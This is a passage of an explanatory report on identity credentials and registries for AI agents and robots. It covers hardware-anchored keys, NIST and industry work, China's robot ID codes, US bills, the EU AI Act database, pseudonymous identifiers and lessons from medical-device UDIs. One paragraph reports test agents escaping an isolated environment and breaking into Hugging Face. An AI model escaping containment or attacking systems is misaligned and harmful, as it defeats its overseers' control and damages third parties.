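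The system is organised like the internet's domain name system. A governance authority sets the rules, a registry operator keeps the central database, and competing registrars enrol agents and issue their credentials. Each credential records which of five tiers the agent's key belongs to. The "sovereign" tier requires a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or equivalent firmware found in many computers, and the "portable" tier requires a smart card or USB security key. "Enclave" and "virtual" keys rely on protected areas of a processor or on a cloud company's software. "Declared" keys are software keys with no hardware protection.

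To enrol an agent in the sovereign tier, the registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate for a key built into the chip, then encrypts a random value so that only that chip can decrypt it. The chip creates a signing key internally and uses the random value to compute and return a proof that the new key is in the certified chip. Finally, the registrar hashes the built-in key and looks for the resulting fingerprint in the central database. The registrar must refuse the enrolment if the fingerprint already belongs to another identity.

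To use a service, the agent signs a fresh challenge from its registrar and receives a token. Drake suggests making tokens valid for about five minutes. The agent must also prove to the service that it controls its key. It can do this by signing each request, including the web address and the content. By default, the service rejects signatures more than 60 seconds old, with a small allowance for differences between clocks.

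Drake changed the design considerably between the April 2026 version and the October one:

| | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitle | "Hardware-Anchored Identity" | "Durable Identity" |
| Core of the identity | A link to a physical device where possible | A permanent record that outlasts any key or device |
| Creating many identities | N identities need N devices | The one-device rule covers only the sovereign and portable tiers |
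| Registries | Several operators, and companies could run their own | One operator for all production use |
| Identifier | Could be descriptive, such as `sensor-unit-4471` | Twenty random consonants |
| Work for the service | Standard login tokens, "zero custom code" | Standard tokens, plus a check that the sender holds the key |
| Intended status | Standards track | Experimental |

The change is partly one of emphasis, since the April version already accepted software keys and let an agent add or replace devices. A single registry is used because one chip could otherwise obtain an identity from each of several independent registries, which would defeat the rule against duplicates. Everyone therefore depends on one operator, and Drake relies on backup copies and a replaceable operator to limit that risk. The random consonants are meant to stop people from registering identities in bulk in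 the hope of getting a valuable name.

"Durable" also means that no outsider can cancel an identity. Under the October rules, only a signature from one of the agent's own active keys can retire the identity. The governance authority can suspend a registrar, but that affects every agent the registrar serves, and each can move to another registrar. These rules protect agents and their owners from arbitrary deletion, but a regulator couldn't use the registry to shut down a dangerous agent. Each service would have to refuse the agent's credentials separately.

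Robots raise two problems that vehicles identified by a VIN do not. If a robot's main board fails, the operator can keep its identity only by using a key that still works to enrol a replacement. Proof of ownership or a repair receipt is not enough, so an operator without a backup key permanently loses control of the identity. Someone who buys a used robot also cannot enrol its old chip under a new sovereign identity, because the registry never frees a fingerprint for reuse.

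The system has had little practical testing. Drake operates the registrar and the two services that accept its credentials, an email service and a chat platform for agents. The reference registry can check and create identities but cannot yet run its other identity commands. Drake has tried the new procedure for enrolling chips only in a proof of concept with four chips.

### What standards bodies had issued by late 2026

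NIST had published advice and proposals by then, but no finished standard for agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. Booth and colleagues asked for comments by 2 April and received over 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NCCoE has since released a summary of the responses, but not the draft project description. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), still gives the status as "Soliciting Comments". On 27 October, NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management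 Systems* (2026), the second post in its series on agents.

Guidance on the tokens themselves is more concrete. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), the guidelines cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. They apply to tokens in general, so an agency could follow them and still have no agreed way to represent a chain of sub-agents.

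Industry groups are working on the same problems. The Coalition for Secure AI published version 1.0 of its guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), in March. In comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, described a mismatch between the fine-grained control people expect over agents and identity systems that are still maturing. At the IETF, a draft called AIMS combines existing standards into a fuller scheme for agents, but its security sections were still unwritten when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April. The FIDO Alliance, the group behind passkeys, is looking at ways to give an agent its own login, tied to a user's identity. NIST's specialists say that work is in its early phases.

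### Stolen and shared keys

A thief can use a stolen API key until someone cancels it. If a token is tied to a private key, a thief who has only the token cannot use it, because he cannot sign the next challenge. A security chip keeps him from copying the key. But an attacker who controls Marlow's computer can use the chip to sign false orders without copying the key, and the supplier will see valid signatures. Drake acknowledges this and leaves the security of the computer to other systems.

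If five agents share a key, a valid signature doesn't show which of the five signed. Cancelling the key also stops all of them, including the four that did nothing wrong.

### A different model behind the same credential

Marlow changed from Model 1 to Model 2 on 1 April and could have kept its key. An operator could also make such a change secretly, perhaps to save money by using a smaller model. The signatures would still be valid, because the key belongs to the agent and the model isn't used to compute them. Drake states that a credential in this system implies nothing about the model.

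An outsider can look for a substitution by comparing outputs. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then calculates whether the two sets of answers plausibly come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin evaluated such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With an average of ten samples per prompt, its median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% across various alterations. When they applied it in the summer of 2024 to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had released. A difference need not mean fraud, because a service might run the right model at lower precision.

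This test is useful for spot checks of open-weight models, but it would be weak evidence in a recall. The tester needs a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders do not have for a closed model such as Claude. An agent's instructions, memory and tools also affect its answers, so different answers may not mean a different model. And a dishonest operator who recognises the test prompts can send those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

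Hardware can provide stronger evidence. Some processors can sign a hash of the software they have loaded, and a service could compare that hash with a list of approved versions. This requires the operator to run the model on machines with such processors and to let outsiders check the result. The check would catch a swapped file but otherwise has the same limits as a model hash.

### One operator with many identities

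Banning an agent has little effect if its operator can return under a new name. In a Sybil attack, one operator creates many identities and uses them to evade bans, exceed limits or fake support from independent parties. Under Drake's scheme, each identity in the top two tiers requires a separate device. If a suitable security key costs $50, a thousand identities cost $50,000. That would deter a spammer who earns a few cents per identity, but not a fraudster who expects to steal $1,000 with each.

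The same rule is awkward for honest companies. A server normally has one TPM, which supports one sovereign identity, but it may run hundreds of agents. The company would have to buy a security key for each agent or accept a lower tier. In the virtual tier, the cloud operator controls how many keys exist, so the scheme offers no protection against that operator. Hosted agents usually run in large data centres and are likely to end up in the virtual tier.

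A dishonest registrar could undermine even the top tiers by inventing fingerprints for nonexistent chips and labeling software keys as hardware. Drake concedes that the central database would catch duplicate fingerprints but not invented ones. The remedies are auditing registrars and withdrawing their accreditation, so a service that relies on a hardware tier is relying on the registrar's honesty.

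### An agent that presents nothing

The supplier can turn away agents without credentials, as Chan suggested for banks. This works where the service knows it is dealing with an agent. On a public shopping website, an agent can log in with its user's password and look like a customer. NIST's specialists acknowledge that businesses may struggle to tell agents from customers, and they expect people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

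NIST's planned demonstration would leave out external agents from untrusted sources, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary of the concept paper by the law firm Hogan Lovells. That is reasonable for a first project, since a company can set rules for its own agents, but strangers' agents are the ones a supplier most needs to identify. They are also the hardest cases, because someone who runs an open-weight model at home to commit fraud has no reason to enrol it anywhere.

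### What a valid signature establishes

If every check succeeds, the supplier knows that whoever sent the order controlled A-17's private key at that moment, and that an issuer it trusts had linked the key to A-17. If something goes wrong later, the company can hardly claim that a stranger typed in "A-17", and will have to argue that someone stole the key or hijacked the agent.

The signature does not establish that the agent will behave safely. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, so proving an agent's identity cannot guarantee how it will behave. Claude Code could have signed every request correctly in the spring of 2026 while the quality of its code declined, and a Waymo car could prove its identity while driving past a school bus.

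Credentials could still help with a recall if they named the release. After learning that Prompt 2 was faulty, the supplier could refuse orders from any agent running R3 or R4, without knowing where those agents ran. This would require the issuer to update Marlow's credential after every change.

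## Registries: what is recorded, by whom and who may look

A valid credential lets a supplier check the one agent it is dealing with. Someone who discovers that Prompt 2 is faulty needs to find every agent that runs it, including agents they have never heard of. That requires a registry, and a search of the registry can find only what somebody has entered.

The company would register Marlow when an event required or prompted it to. For a car, that event is usually the purchase. For an agent, it could be release, first use, or the first attempt to use a service that refuses unregistered agents. The company would then enter the identifier, the provider and deployer, a contact who answers messages, the current release and its parts, and a status such as "active" or "suspended".

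Keeping the entry up to date is harder than creating it. Marlow went through three changes in three months, and different people may have known about each one. A model's provider knows when it replaces the model, but perhaps only the deployer knows that someone rewrote the prompt. If nobody updates the entry in May, it still shows Prompt 1, and a recall of Prompt 2 misses Marlow. An outdated entry may even do more harm than a missing one, because a supplier who finds a clean entry has less reason to be careful than one who finds none.

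### China's 29-character robot code

China already has a registry for humanoid robots. A standards committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) launched it in May 2026, along with a standard that gives every robot a 29-character code. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) explains the four parts:

| Characters | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2 | Country of origin |
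| 4 | Manufacturer |
| 6 | Product model |
| 17 | Serial number of the individual robot |

The code identifies a single machine, unlike a UDI with only a lot number. It stays the same for the robot's life, but people are supposed to update the entry linked to it. 周 (Zhou, 2026) reports the rules for the state news agency in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*. Every humanoid robot sold or used in China must be on file in a product information system. A repairer who replaces a key part needs authorisation and must bind the code to the robot again and retest the robot. Before recycling, someone must erase all stored data and release everything linked to the code. Scrapped robots may not return to the market, even after refurbishment, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026).

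Re-binding lets an authorised repairer attach a robot's old code to the altered machine, so its history survives. In Drake's proposed registry, by contrast, an operator who has lost every working key also loses the robot's identity. Retesting the altered robot is just as important, because the earlier results came from a robot with different parts. But the registry then depends on the repairers, because if one of them skips the retest, it will list the altered robot as tested when nobody has checked it.

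The re-binding rule concerns physical parts, but a software update can change a robot's behaviour at least as much as a new arm can. The code has no segment for the software version, so to recall a faulty release, the manufacturer would have to look up each robot's version in the robot's registry entry or in company records. The entry may well hold enough detail for that, since The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* describes a system that logs joint wear, battery status and the history of the robot's AI training. Passers-by who scan the code with a phone see only the manufacturer, model and production date.

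Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the standards committee, gives liability as a reason for keeping such records. After an accident, it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a product defect without trustworthy data from the time. The rule on erasure protects the last owner's privacy, but it may work against this purpose by destroying evidence of a fault discovered later. A copy in the registry would preserve that evidence along with whatever the owner wanted erased.

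It is less clear whether anyone has to take part. Guangming Daily reported in June that only group standards existed so far, which in China are voluntary standards issued by associations, and that mandatory national ones were still in preparation, although Xinhua describes a strict rule of "no code, no market access". On 6 November, MIIT published draft interim measures that would extend the codes from humanoids to all robots, including industrial and service robots. IT之家 (ITHome) points out in *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (2026) that the national standard behind the draft is also voluntary in itself, but becomes binding in practice once a government rule refers to it. MIIT took comments until 5 December, so the system was not yet compulsory by then, though a manufacturer that expects the rule has good reason to join early.

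The draft also divides the code differently, into manufacturer, product description, sequence number and "other" codes. Robots that already have the 29-character code may therefore need a new code, or a table that converts between the two.

By June, the platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots of over 200 models from more than 100 companies. Unitree, one of the best-known manufacturers, had connected all its machines. In November, IT之家 repeated these totals and dated them to May, so no newer public count shows whether the registry has kept up with production. Xinhua reports more than 500 key enterprises in the industry. Some probably make parts and have no robots to register, but a registry with 100 companies could still be missing many manufacturers.

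The standard requires manufacturers to recall robots when they discover a common defect. Neither Xinhua nor IT之家 reports a recall that used the codes. The registry should make it easy to list every robot of a faulty model, but the standard's effect on repairs is still only a prediction.

### Two American bills

Two bills in the US Congress would create lists of software agents. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would put the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, in charge of a list covering "custodial user agents", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on their behalf. The June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) defines a large platform as one that had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. These platforms would have to let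 agents in through a special interface, and an agent's provider would have to register with the FTC before the agent used it. This requirement would also apply to people who run an agent only for themselves, such as a hobbyist with a home-made shopping agent.

The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they meet the terms, known as self-attestation. It would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, or an independent certification body could do so. The draft does not require the agent to wait for the result, so a false declaration might go unchallenged for almost six months.

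Under the draft, the FTC could deregister a provider that broke its duties, which include protecting users' data and keeping real-time records of what the agent did. Platforms could refuse an agent if its provider had not registered, if it repeatedly facilitated fraud, or if the user had withdrawn consent. NIST would identify or develop standards for checking an agent's registration and passing on revocations in real time. Because deregistration applies to the whole provider, it could shut out the provider's harmless agents along with the dangerous one.

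The registration clause of the *AI AGENT Act* covers providers, although the bill summary from Sen. Mark Warner's office describes a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents". The clause leaves the terms of registration to the FTC and doesn't mention models, prompts or tools. Unless the FTC added such fields, nobody could search the registry for every agent built on a given model.

Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, and the official U.S. Senate record lists no other sponsor. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the bill is pending in the Senate Commerce Committee and notes that it does not settle who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorised.

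Under the Stop Rogue AI Act, each organisation would keep its own list of AI agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) first reported the bill on 3 September. Its sponsors, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, date its introduction to 9 September. NIST would write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's systems, keeping a continuous inventory of them, verifying who built and operates each one, and cutting off its access if necessary. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, according to Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The training firm Enterprise DNA reads the bill as making adoption voluntary for other companies.

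The one advantage of this kind of inventory over a registry is that someone actively looks for agents. No registry search showed the unregistered copy of Marlow on an employee's laptop, but a scan of the office network might find it. However, the inventory covers only one organisation. A provider that discovers a fault in its agent still has to find out which organisations to warn, and it cannot search their private lists.

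### A European database and a registry without an owner

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires a database of "high-risk" AI systems, which are those for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must enter its own name and contact details, the system's name, its intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, the countries where it is available, and its status, which can be "recalled". Most entries will be open to everyone. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only authorities can see, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

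*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act does not define "agent" and that the rules that apply depend on what the agent does. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, but one that matches invoices to purchase orders normally isn't. Marlow would therefore not be in the database, even if a fault in it cost the company a lot of money.

The database also omits many of the users whose systems might need repair. Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system, but private companies generally do not have to. A job applicant could look up an AI recruitment agent and find its provider. But a regulator that wanted a list of the private firms using the agent would have to ask the provider, which may not know them all if it sold through resellers.

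The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, with 2 December 2027 as the latest starting date for the uses on this list. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on that date. Until the rules apply, the database cannot provide much evidence about whether registration helps.

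ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal by Marco De Rossi and colleagues, uses no central authority. It runs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can register an agent and receive a numbered token. The token points to a file with the agent's name, its description and the addresses where other programs can reach it. The token's owner can change the file or transfer the token. Two further registries hold feedback from clients and the results of checks by outside validators.

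Nobody can quietly delete an agent's record from such a ledger, and no single company can lock competitors out. But nobody checks who the owner is, so an owner can register the same agent a hundred times and have some copies praise the others, a Sybil problem acknowledged in the proposal. If Marlow turned out to be dangerous, anyone could attach a warning to its record, but no one would have the power to suspend it or the duty to contact its users.

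| System | What leads to an entry | What it lists | Who fills it in | Who can look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's robot codes | Making and selling a robot | Each robot | Manufacturers, then repairers | Anyone, for basic facts |
| AI AGENT Act (bill) | Using a large platform's agent interface | Providers | Providers | Left open in the registration clause |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (bill) | Running on an organisation's systems | Each agent found there | The organisation | The organisation |
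| EU database | Putting a high-risk system on the market | Systems, and their use by public bodies | Providers and public bodies | Mostly everyone |
| ERC-8004 | The owner's choice | Agents | Owners | Everyone |

### Who stays out

People who plan to misuse an agent have the least reason to register it. Suppose 950 of 1,000 agents have honest operators and 50 have dishonest ones. If 90% of the honest operators and 10% of the dishonest ones register, the registry contains 855 + 5 = 860 agents. It covers 86% of all agents but misses 45 of the 50 that the police would most like to find.

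The numbers are invented, but they show that a registry is better suited to recalls than to catching criminals. An ordinary fault is likely to affect honest operators' agents in the same way as everyone else's, so a recall could reach up to 90% of the honest ones. Of the 140 unregistered agents, 45 (32%) have dishonest operators, compared with 5 of the 860 registered ones (0.6%). A bank could therefore reasonably ask more questions of an agent without an entry, although about two out of three such agents would have honest operators.

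This only works if the bank can tell that it is dealing with an agent. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the AI AGENT Act is written for agents that enter a platform through a separate channel and does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and acts as the user.

A registry can also miss agents that have not been released. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 700 agents carried out the attack. Warner cited the incident when introducing the AI AGENT Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, although the discussion draft dates from June, before the break-in. Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office cited it in support of the Stop Rogue AI Act. But a register of agents that companies offer to the public would not have listed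 the attackers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI reported its agents' role five days later. An identifier might have shortened that delay, but only if the agents had presented it during the break-in.

Drone registration in the United States offers a precedent. In December 2015, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring owners to register most drones heavier than 250 grams. A court struck down the rule for hobbyists in 2017, and Congress restored it the same year. A hobbyist pays $5 for three years, and one registration covers all the drones they own. Compliance is hard to measure because the number of registrations doesn't show how many drones are registered, and unregistered drones leave no record.

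The FAA then added Remote ID, a radio signal that gives the drone's identifier, its position, and the position of its operator or take-off point. People nearby can pick up the signal. The FAA began full enforcement in March 2024. New drones with a built-in transmitter test it before take-off and are not supposed to fly if it fails, so ordinary buyers comply without effort. People who build their own drones have to add a transmitter or fly in approved areas, but someone who flies contraband into a prison can leave the transmitter off.

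Agents divide in a similar way. The provider of a hosted agent could register it automatically, and most users would never notice. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home, like the drone builder, would have to register the agent themselves. Automatic registration would probably increase coverage more than penalties would, but it would increase it least among agents that nobody supervises.

The people meant to use the drone system also had trouble with it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Drones* (2024) that the police agencies it spoke to knew little about Remote ID or how it could help their investigations. The FAA was developing a way for them to look up registration details but had no timeline for releasing it. A police officer could therefore receive a valid identifier but have no quick way to find the owner, so the registry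 would be almost no help in stopping the flight.

### Surveillance and the advantage of size

A complete registry of personal agents would reveal a lot about users' private lives. People ask agents about their illnesses, have them book trips and let them answer messages, so even a list of who uses which specialised agent could disclose something private. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) expects the FTC's registry to track which agents users choose. The draft's registration clause does not clearly require this, but if the FTC kept such a record, it would know a good deal about millions of people who had done nothing wrong. Logs of a household robot's activity could raise the same problem.

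Lawmakers could restrict compulsory registration to the agents of businesses and public bodies and treat personal agents more like ordinary online accounts. This would protect most people from surveillance. It would also exempt individuals who run scam calls, unless telephone companies required an identifier from every agent that makes calls.

The other common worry is that registration favours large firms, because a company with a legal department can fill in forms, pay for certification and answer regulators' questions more cheaply per agent than a start-up can. Warner's bill has the opposite aim. It would force the biggest platforms to admit other companies' agents on the same terms as users, with registration as a condition of entry. The draft contains several protections for small providers. A platform that turns an agent away under its security standards must give reasons and report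 the refusal to the FTC. The provider has 14 days to fix the problem and can appeal. The draft also bars the FTC from recognising a certification body that gets most of its revenue from a single agent provider or large platform.

These protections are useful, but large firms would keep some of their advantage. Certification creates a presumption that the provider complies with the law, and firms that can afford certification will get that benefit. Losing access to a platform for two weeks may also harm a start-up more than a rival with many products. The Stop Rogue AI Act has the support of Palo Alto Networks, Infoblox and GoDaddy, which sell network security or internet naming services and could gain customers if companies had to track and name their agents. Their interest is a reason to want standards open enough for others to implement, but it does not make the proposal a bad one.

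### Pseudonyms that a third party can trace

A registry can limit who sees the owner of each agent or robot. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry and regulators. The design uses pairwise pseudonymous identifiers (PPIDs). "Pairwise" normally means that an agent has a different pseudonym for each party it deals with. The agent Marlow might be 7F3C to its paper supplier and B21E to a courier, and neither pseudonym would reveal the company behind the agent.

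A registry could generate these pseudonyms with a formula such as

p = F(K, a, c)

where a is the agent's permanent identifier, c is the counterparty and K is a secret that only the registry knows. F is a keyed hash, which gives the same result each time for the same inputs but which nobody can compute without K. The supplier therefore recognises 7F3C when it places another order. If the supplier and the courier compare their records, however, they cannot tell from the pseudonyms that they have the same customer.

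Marlow's next order for printer paper would then go like this:

1. The company registers Marlow with a third-party registry and shows that it is the legal person responsible for the agent.
2. The registry issues the pseudonym 7F3C for dealings with the supplier.
3. Marlow presents 7F3C with its order. The supplier can ignore it, ask the registry only whether it is valid, or ask for particular facts from the agent's profile.
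4. If the order causes harm, the supplier or an investigator gives 7F3C to the registry, which can trace it to the company. Sensitive records could sit with a neutral escrow service that releases them only after due process of law.

The profile would be the most useful part in a recall. Hadfield and colleagues want it to include an "agent bill of materials", which lists the models the agent uses, the evaluations it has been through and its provider. The registry could then find every agent that uses Model 1 and warn its principal without publishing anyone's name. It could also tell each supplier which of the pseudonyms in its records belong to affected agents. The protocol should also track an agent's genealogy, to account for copies and offshoots. Hadfield and colleagues argue that the design would not need a new law or public body, because companies could begin with existing standards.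 However, dishonest operators could stay out while participation is voluntary.

Marlow needs a separate key, as well as a separate pseudonym, for each company. If it signs its orders to both companies with the same key, they can link the orders by matching the public key. The delivery address on an order for printer paper also reveals who the customer is. Pseudonyms work best for services that need little personal information, such as looking up prices.

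Giving an agent a different pseudonym for each company also makes it harder for honest companies to warn each other. If a supplier and a courier both knew an agent as A-17, a supplier that caught it committing fraud could tell the courier to refuse it. If the supplier knows the agent only as 7F3C, that name means nothing to the courier. The registry has to decide whether the accusation is credible and, if so, pass on the warning under the name the courier knows.

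All of this requires great trust in the third party. It has to check principals properly, because a pseudonym that leads to an invented company is useless. It has to protect K and the list of owners, since a single leak would let outsiders connect years of transactions that people believed were separate. It has to stay available and solvent for as long as anyone might need to trace an agent. Every time a supplier asks whether a pseudonym is valid, the registry also learns that a certain agent is dealing with that supplier, which puts it in a good position to carry out the surveillance it is meant to prevent.

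Dividing the work would reduce some of these risks. The registry could encrypt the principal's name and give half of the key to an escrow service, so that neither could read the name alone. If the agent carried signed proofs of validity, the supplier would not have to check with the registry each time, although the proofs would have to expire soon after issue for revocation to take effect quickly. But a government that controls both the registry and the escrow service could order them to combine their halves of the key, and due process protects the agent's owner only where courts are willing to refuse such an order.

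## Whether anyone records the identifier: the experience of medical devices

Suppose Marlow is in a registry, shows its identifier to every business it deals with, and turns out to have sent wrong payments throughout March. Someone has to find the businesses that received those payments. The company's records may be incomplete, and an unregistered copy of Marlow has left no records there. The businesses can search their own records for the identifier, but only if they recorded it.

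Hospitals have the same problem when a manufacturer recalls an implant. American manufacturers have put unique device identifiers (UDIs) on implants for about a decade, yet a hospital may still have to read files for days to find out which patients received a particular model.

### Following a hip implant

An artificial hip usually has four main parts: a stem that goes into the thigh bone, a ball on top of it, a shell in the pelvis and a liner between the ball and the shell. Suppose a manufacturer discovers that one lot of ceramic balls can crack. Each ball came in a box with a barcode for the model and lot, and the manufacturer knows which hospitals bought them, but the hospitals then have to find the patients who received them.

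The code can get lost as early as the storeroom. Symmetric Health Solutions' *CMS Just Made UDIs a Compliance Requirement*, a post by a company that sells product data to hospitals, describes stock lists with missing or outdated product codes and duplicate entries. In a hip replacement, the surgeon may choose the size of the ball after the operation has begun, so staff can't complete the record beforehand. Somebody should scan the box of the ball that the surgeon uses before it is thrown away, because a label on the ball can't be read once it is inside the patient.

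Even a correctly scanned identifier may stay in the stock system if the hospital hasn't connected that system to its patient records. Finally, the hospital sends a claim to the insurer. The standard American claim has no field for the UDI, so the insurer learns that the patient received a new hip but not which ball is in it.

Hospital staff often say that barcodes don't scan, or that a box has so many that they can't tell which to use. GS1 US, which administers American product barcodes, tested these explanations at a large hospital network. Healthcare Packaging's *Bridging the Barcode Divide* reports that the GS1 US team scanned more than 12,000 barcodes over three days in storerooms, operating rooms and specialty departments, and that very few failed. Half of the packages had just one barcode, and another 27% could easily have been changed to have one. Some of the trouble came from older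 scanners that worked poorly in dim light and from others that were not set up to recognise the type of barcode on the box. GS1 US has an interest in showing that barcodes work, and one network may not be typical. The article also gives no figure for how many implants staff scanned during real operations, which is what matters in a recall.

Small losses can add up along the way. Giori, Radin and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Extractability and Accuracy of Electronic Health Record Data*, used software to identify hip implants in the records of the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the health system for American veterans. The records covered 45,351 operations from 2000 to 2017. A surgeon checked 100 of these by hand, which involved 391 main parts:

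| Stage | Parts left | Reasons for the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Main parts to identify | 391 | |
| Surgeon found the right part number somewhere in the record | 352 | 39 numbers missing |
| Software found the right number | 322 | 14 in the wrong record, 11 with extra characters, 5 entered wrongly |
| Number was in the product database | 308 | 14 old part numbers |
| Software matched it to the right entry | 288 | 3 confusions of upper and lower case, 1 number too short, 16 unexplained |
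| Software recognised the kind of part | 283 | 5 misclassified, such as a stem listed as a ball |

No stage lost more than a tenth of the parts that reached it, but together the stages lost 28% of the parts. The software identified every main part in only about half of the operations. For operations from 2014 on, it identified roughly 80% to 95% of the parts. These figures don't measure how well UDIs work, because staff had typed part numbers into a free-text field and many of the operations took place before UDIs existed. Scanning would have prevented most of the typing errors, but it would not have added old parts to the database.

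### A regulator with power over the label

The FDA issued its UDI rule in 2013. Manufacturers of the highest-risk devices had to comply from September 2014, those of other implants from September 2015, and those of simpler devices later. Getting UDIs onto most types of device took nearly ten years, according to *US government audit identifies ‘challenges’ in FDA’s monitoring of medical devices*, an article by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

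GAO's *Medical Devices* (July 2024), a report by Congress's audit office, found that health care providers and insurers generally do not capture UDIs in patients' records and claims. The finding is based on what officials at the FDA and at the centre that runs the FDA's network of health data said, and the report gives no percentage. Madris Kinard, a former FDA analyst who now runs a company that analyses device incidents, told ICIJ that some hospitals record UDIs for heart valves but that nobody collects them for surgical staples and mesh. Mesh is cheap, but a patient may need several more operations if it fails.

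The FDA can make manufacturers print the code, but it has no authority to make hospitals record it or put it on their bills. A separate federal office runs a voluntary certification programme for record software. Certified products must have a field for the UDIs of implants, but hospitals can leave it empty. One health system and two doctors' associations told GAO about the difficulties of collecting the codes, including extra administrative work and the lack of a consistent method. The hospital pays for the scanners and the staff time, while much of the benefit goes to researchers, regulators and patients at other hospitals.

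Missing codes also limit which devices the FDA can monitor. In 2012, Congress told the agency to search health data for device problems rather than only wait for reports. Twelve years later, the agency was preparing to start with two kinds of device. It chose one of these, the surgical robots used to remove gallbladders, because records and claims are more likely to show when a hospital has used them. By April 2024, it had one of the two to six organisations it wanted to supply data for the first stage.

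### The attempt to put the code on the bill

Patients often go to a different hospital when an implant causes problems, and that hospital may not be able to see the first one's records, however reliably the first one scans its implants. FDA (2023) made this argument in a letter supporting UDIs on insurance claims, which can follow a patient from one hospital to another.

In the veterans' data, about 85% of the DePuy ASR shells, which the manufacturer recalled in 2010, seemed to last ten years, compared with 54% to 57% in foreign registries. Giori and colleagues could not see replacements done outside the VHA, which probably explains part of the difference. The ASR was still one of the two worst shells in their data, which was enough to raise suspicion, but the gaps in the records made the implant look much safer than it was.

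The health department's inspector general wanted device information on claims. Without it, the government could not track how much Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, spent on replacing recalled or defective devices, according to a 2016 finding reported by MedTech Dive.

Adding UDIs to claims had been under discussion since 2013. Pew, a charitable foundation, requested the change from X12, the organisation that maintains the format for electronic claims. Two hospital systems and the insurer Aetna supported the request. Hospital and physician groups objected that it would create unnecessary burdens, according to Citeline's *Pressure On CMS To Add UDI To Claims Forms Continues*. A committee with members from both sides worked out a compromise. The new field would hold only the part of the UDI that identifies the model, only for high-risk implants, and only if the hospital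 and the insurer both agreed to use it.

This would have helped only partly with the cracked balls. The insurer could have listed every patient with that model, but could not have told from the claims which of them had a ball from the bad lot.

In a June 2023 letter to the health secretary, NCVHS (2023), the committee that advises him on data standards, did not recommend the new version of the claims format. According to GAO, the committee's stated reasons did not include the device field, but the field was part of the new version and could not be introduced without it. The FDA wrote back that it was disappointed.

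X12 recommended a newer version in December 2025. By May 2026, an industry consultation on it had collected 120 survey responses, according to WEDI (2026), a group concerned with electronic health data, but an older version without the device field was still mandatory. Before a new version becomes mandatory, the advisory committee normally holds hearings and makes a recommendation, and the government then has to draft and finalise a rule. Even if the new version has a device field and becomes mandatory, hospitals and insurers might still be free not to use the field, as under the compromise.

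### Medicare's requirement from 2027

Hospitals now have a stronger reason to record UDIs. In August 2026, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, finalised a rule that adds a measure on implant UDIs to its programme for hospitals' electronic records. The measure applies from 2027, according to the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026). Hospitals that don't meet the programme's requirements can lose part of their Medicare payment increase, so CMS can influence hospital record-keeping in a way the FDA cannot.

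The measure's effect is uncertain. The April proposal would require hospitals to attest that they capture UDIs, but a hospital that records UDIs for 60% of its implants and one that records them for 99% might both attest to this. According to Symmetric Health Solutions, CMS also asked for advice on designing a later measure with a numerator and a denominator, and on whether record software should check each code against the FDA's database.

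A hospital's recording rate is hard to measure because the total number of implants is hard to count. An implant that nobody records is also missing from the hospital's list of implants. The hospital could count hip operations from its bills instead, but one operation may involve four parts and another only one. Without a reliable total, a high recording rate could just mean that the unrecorded implants were left out of the calculation.

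### Whether recorded codes speed up recalls

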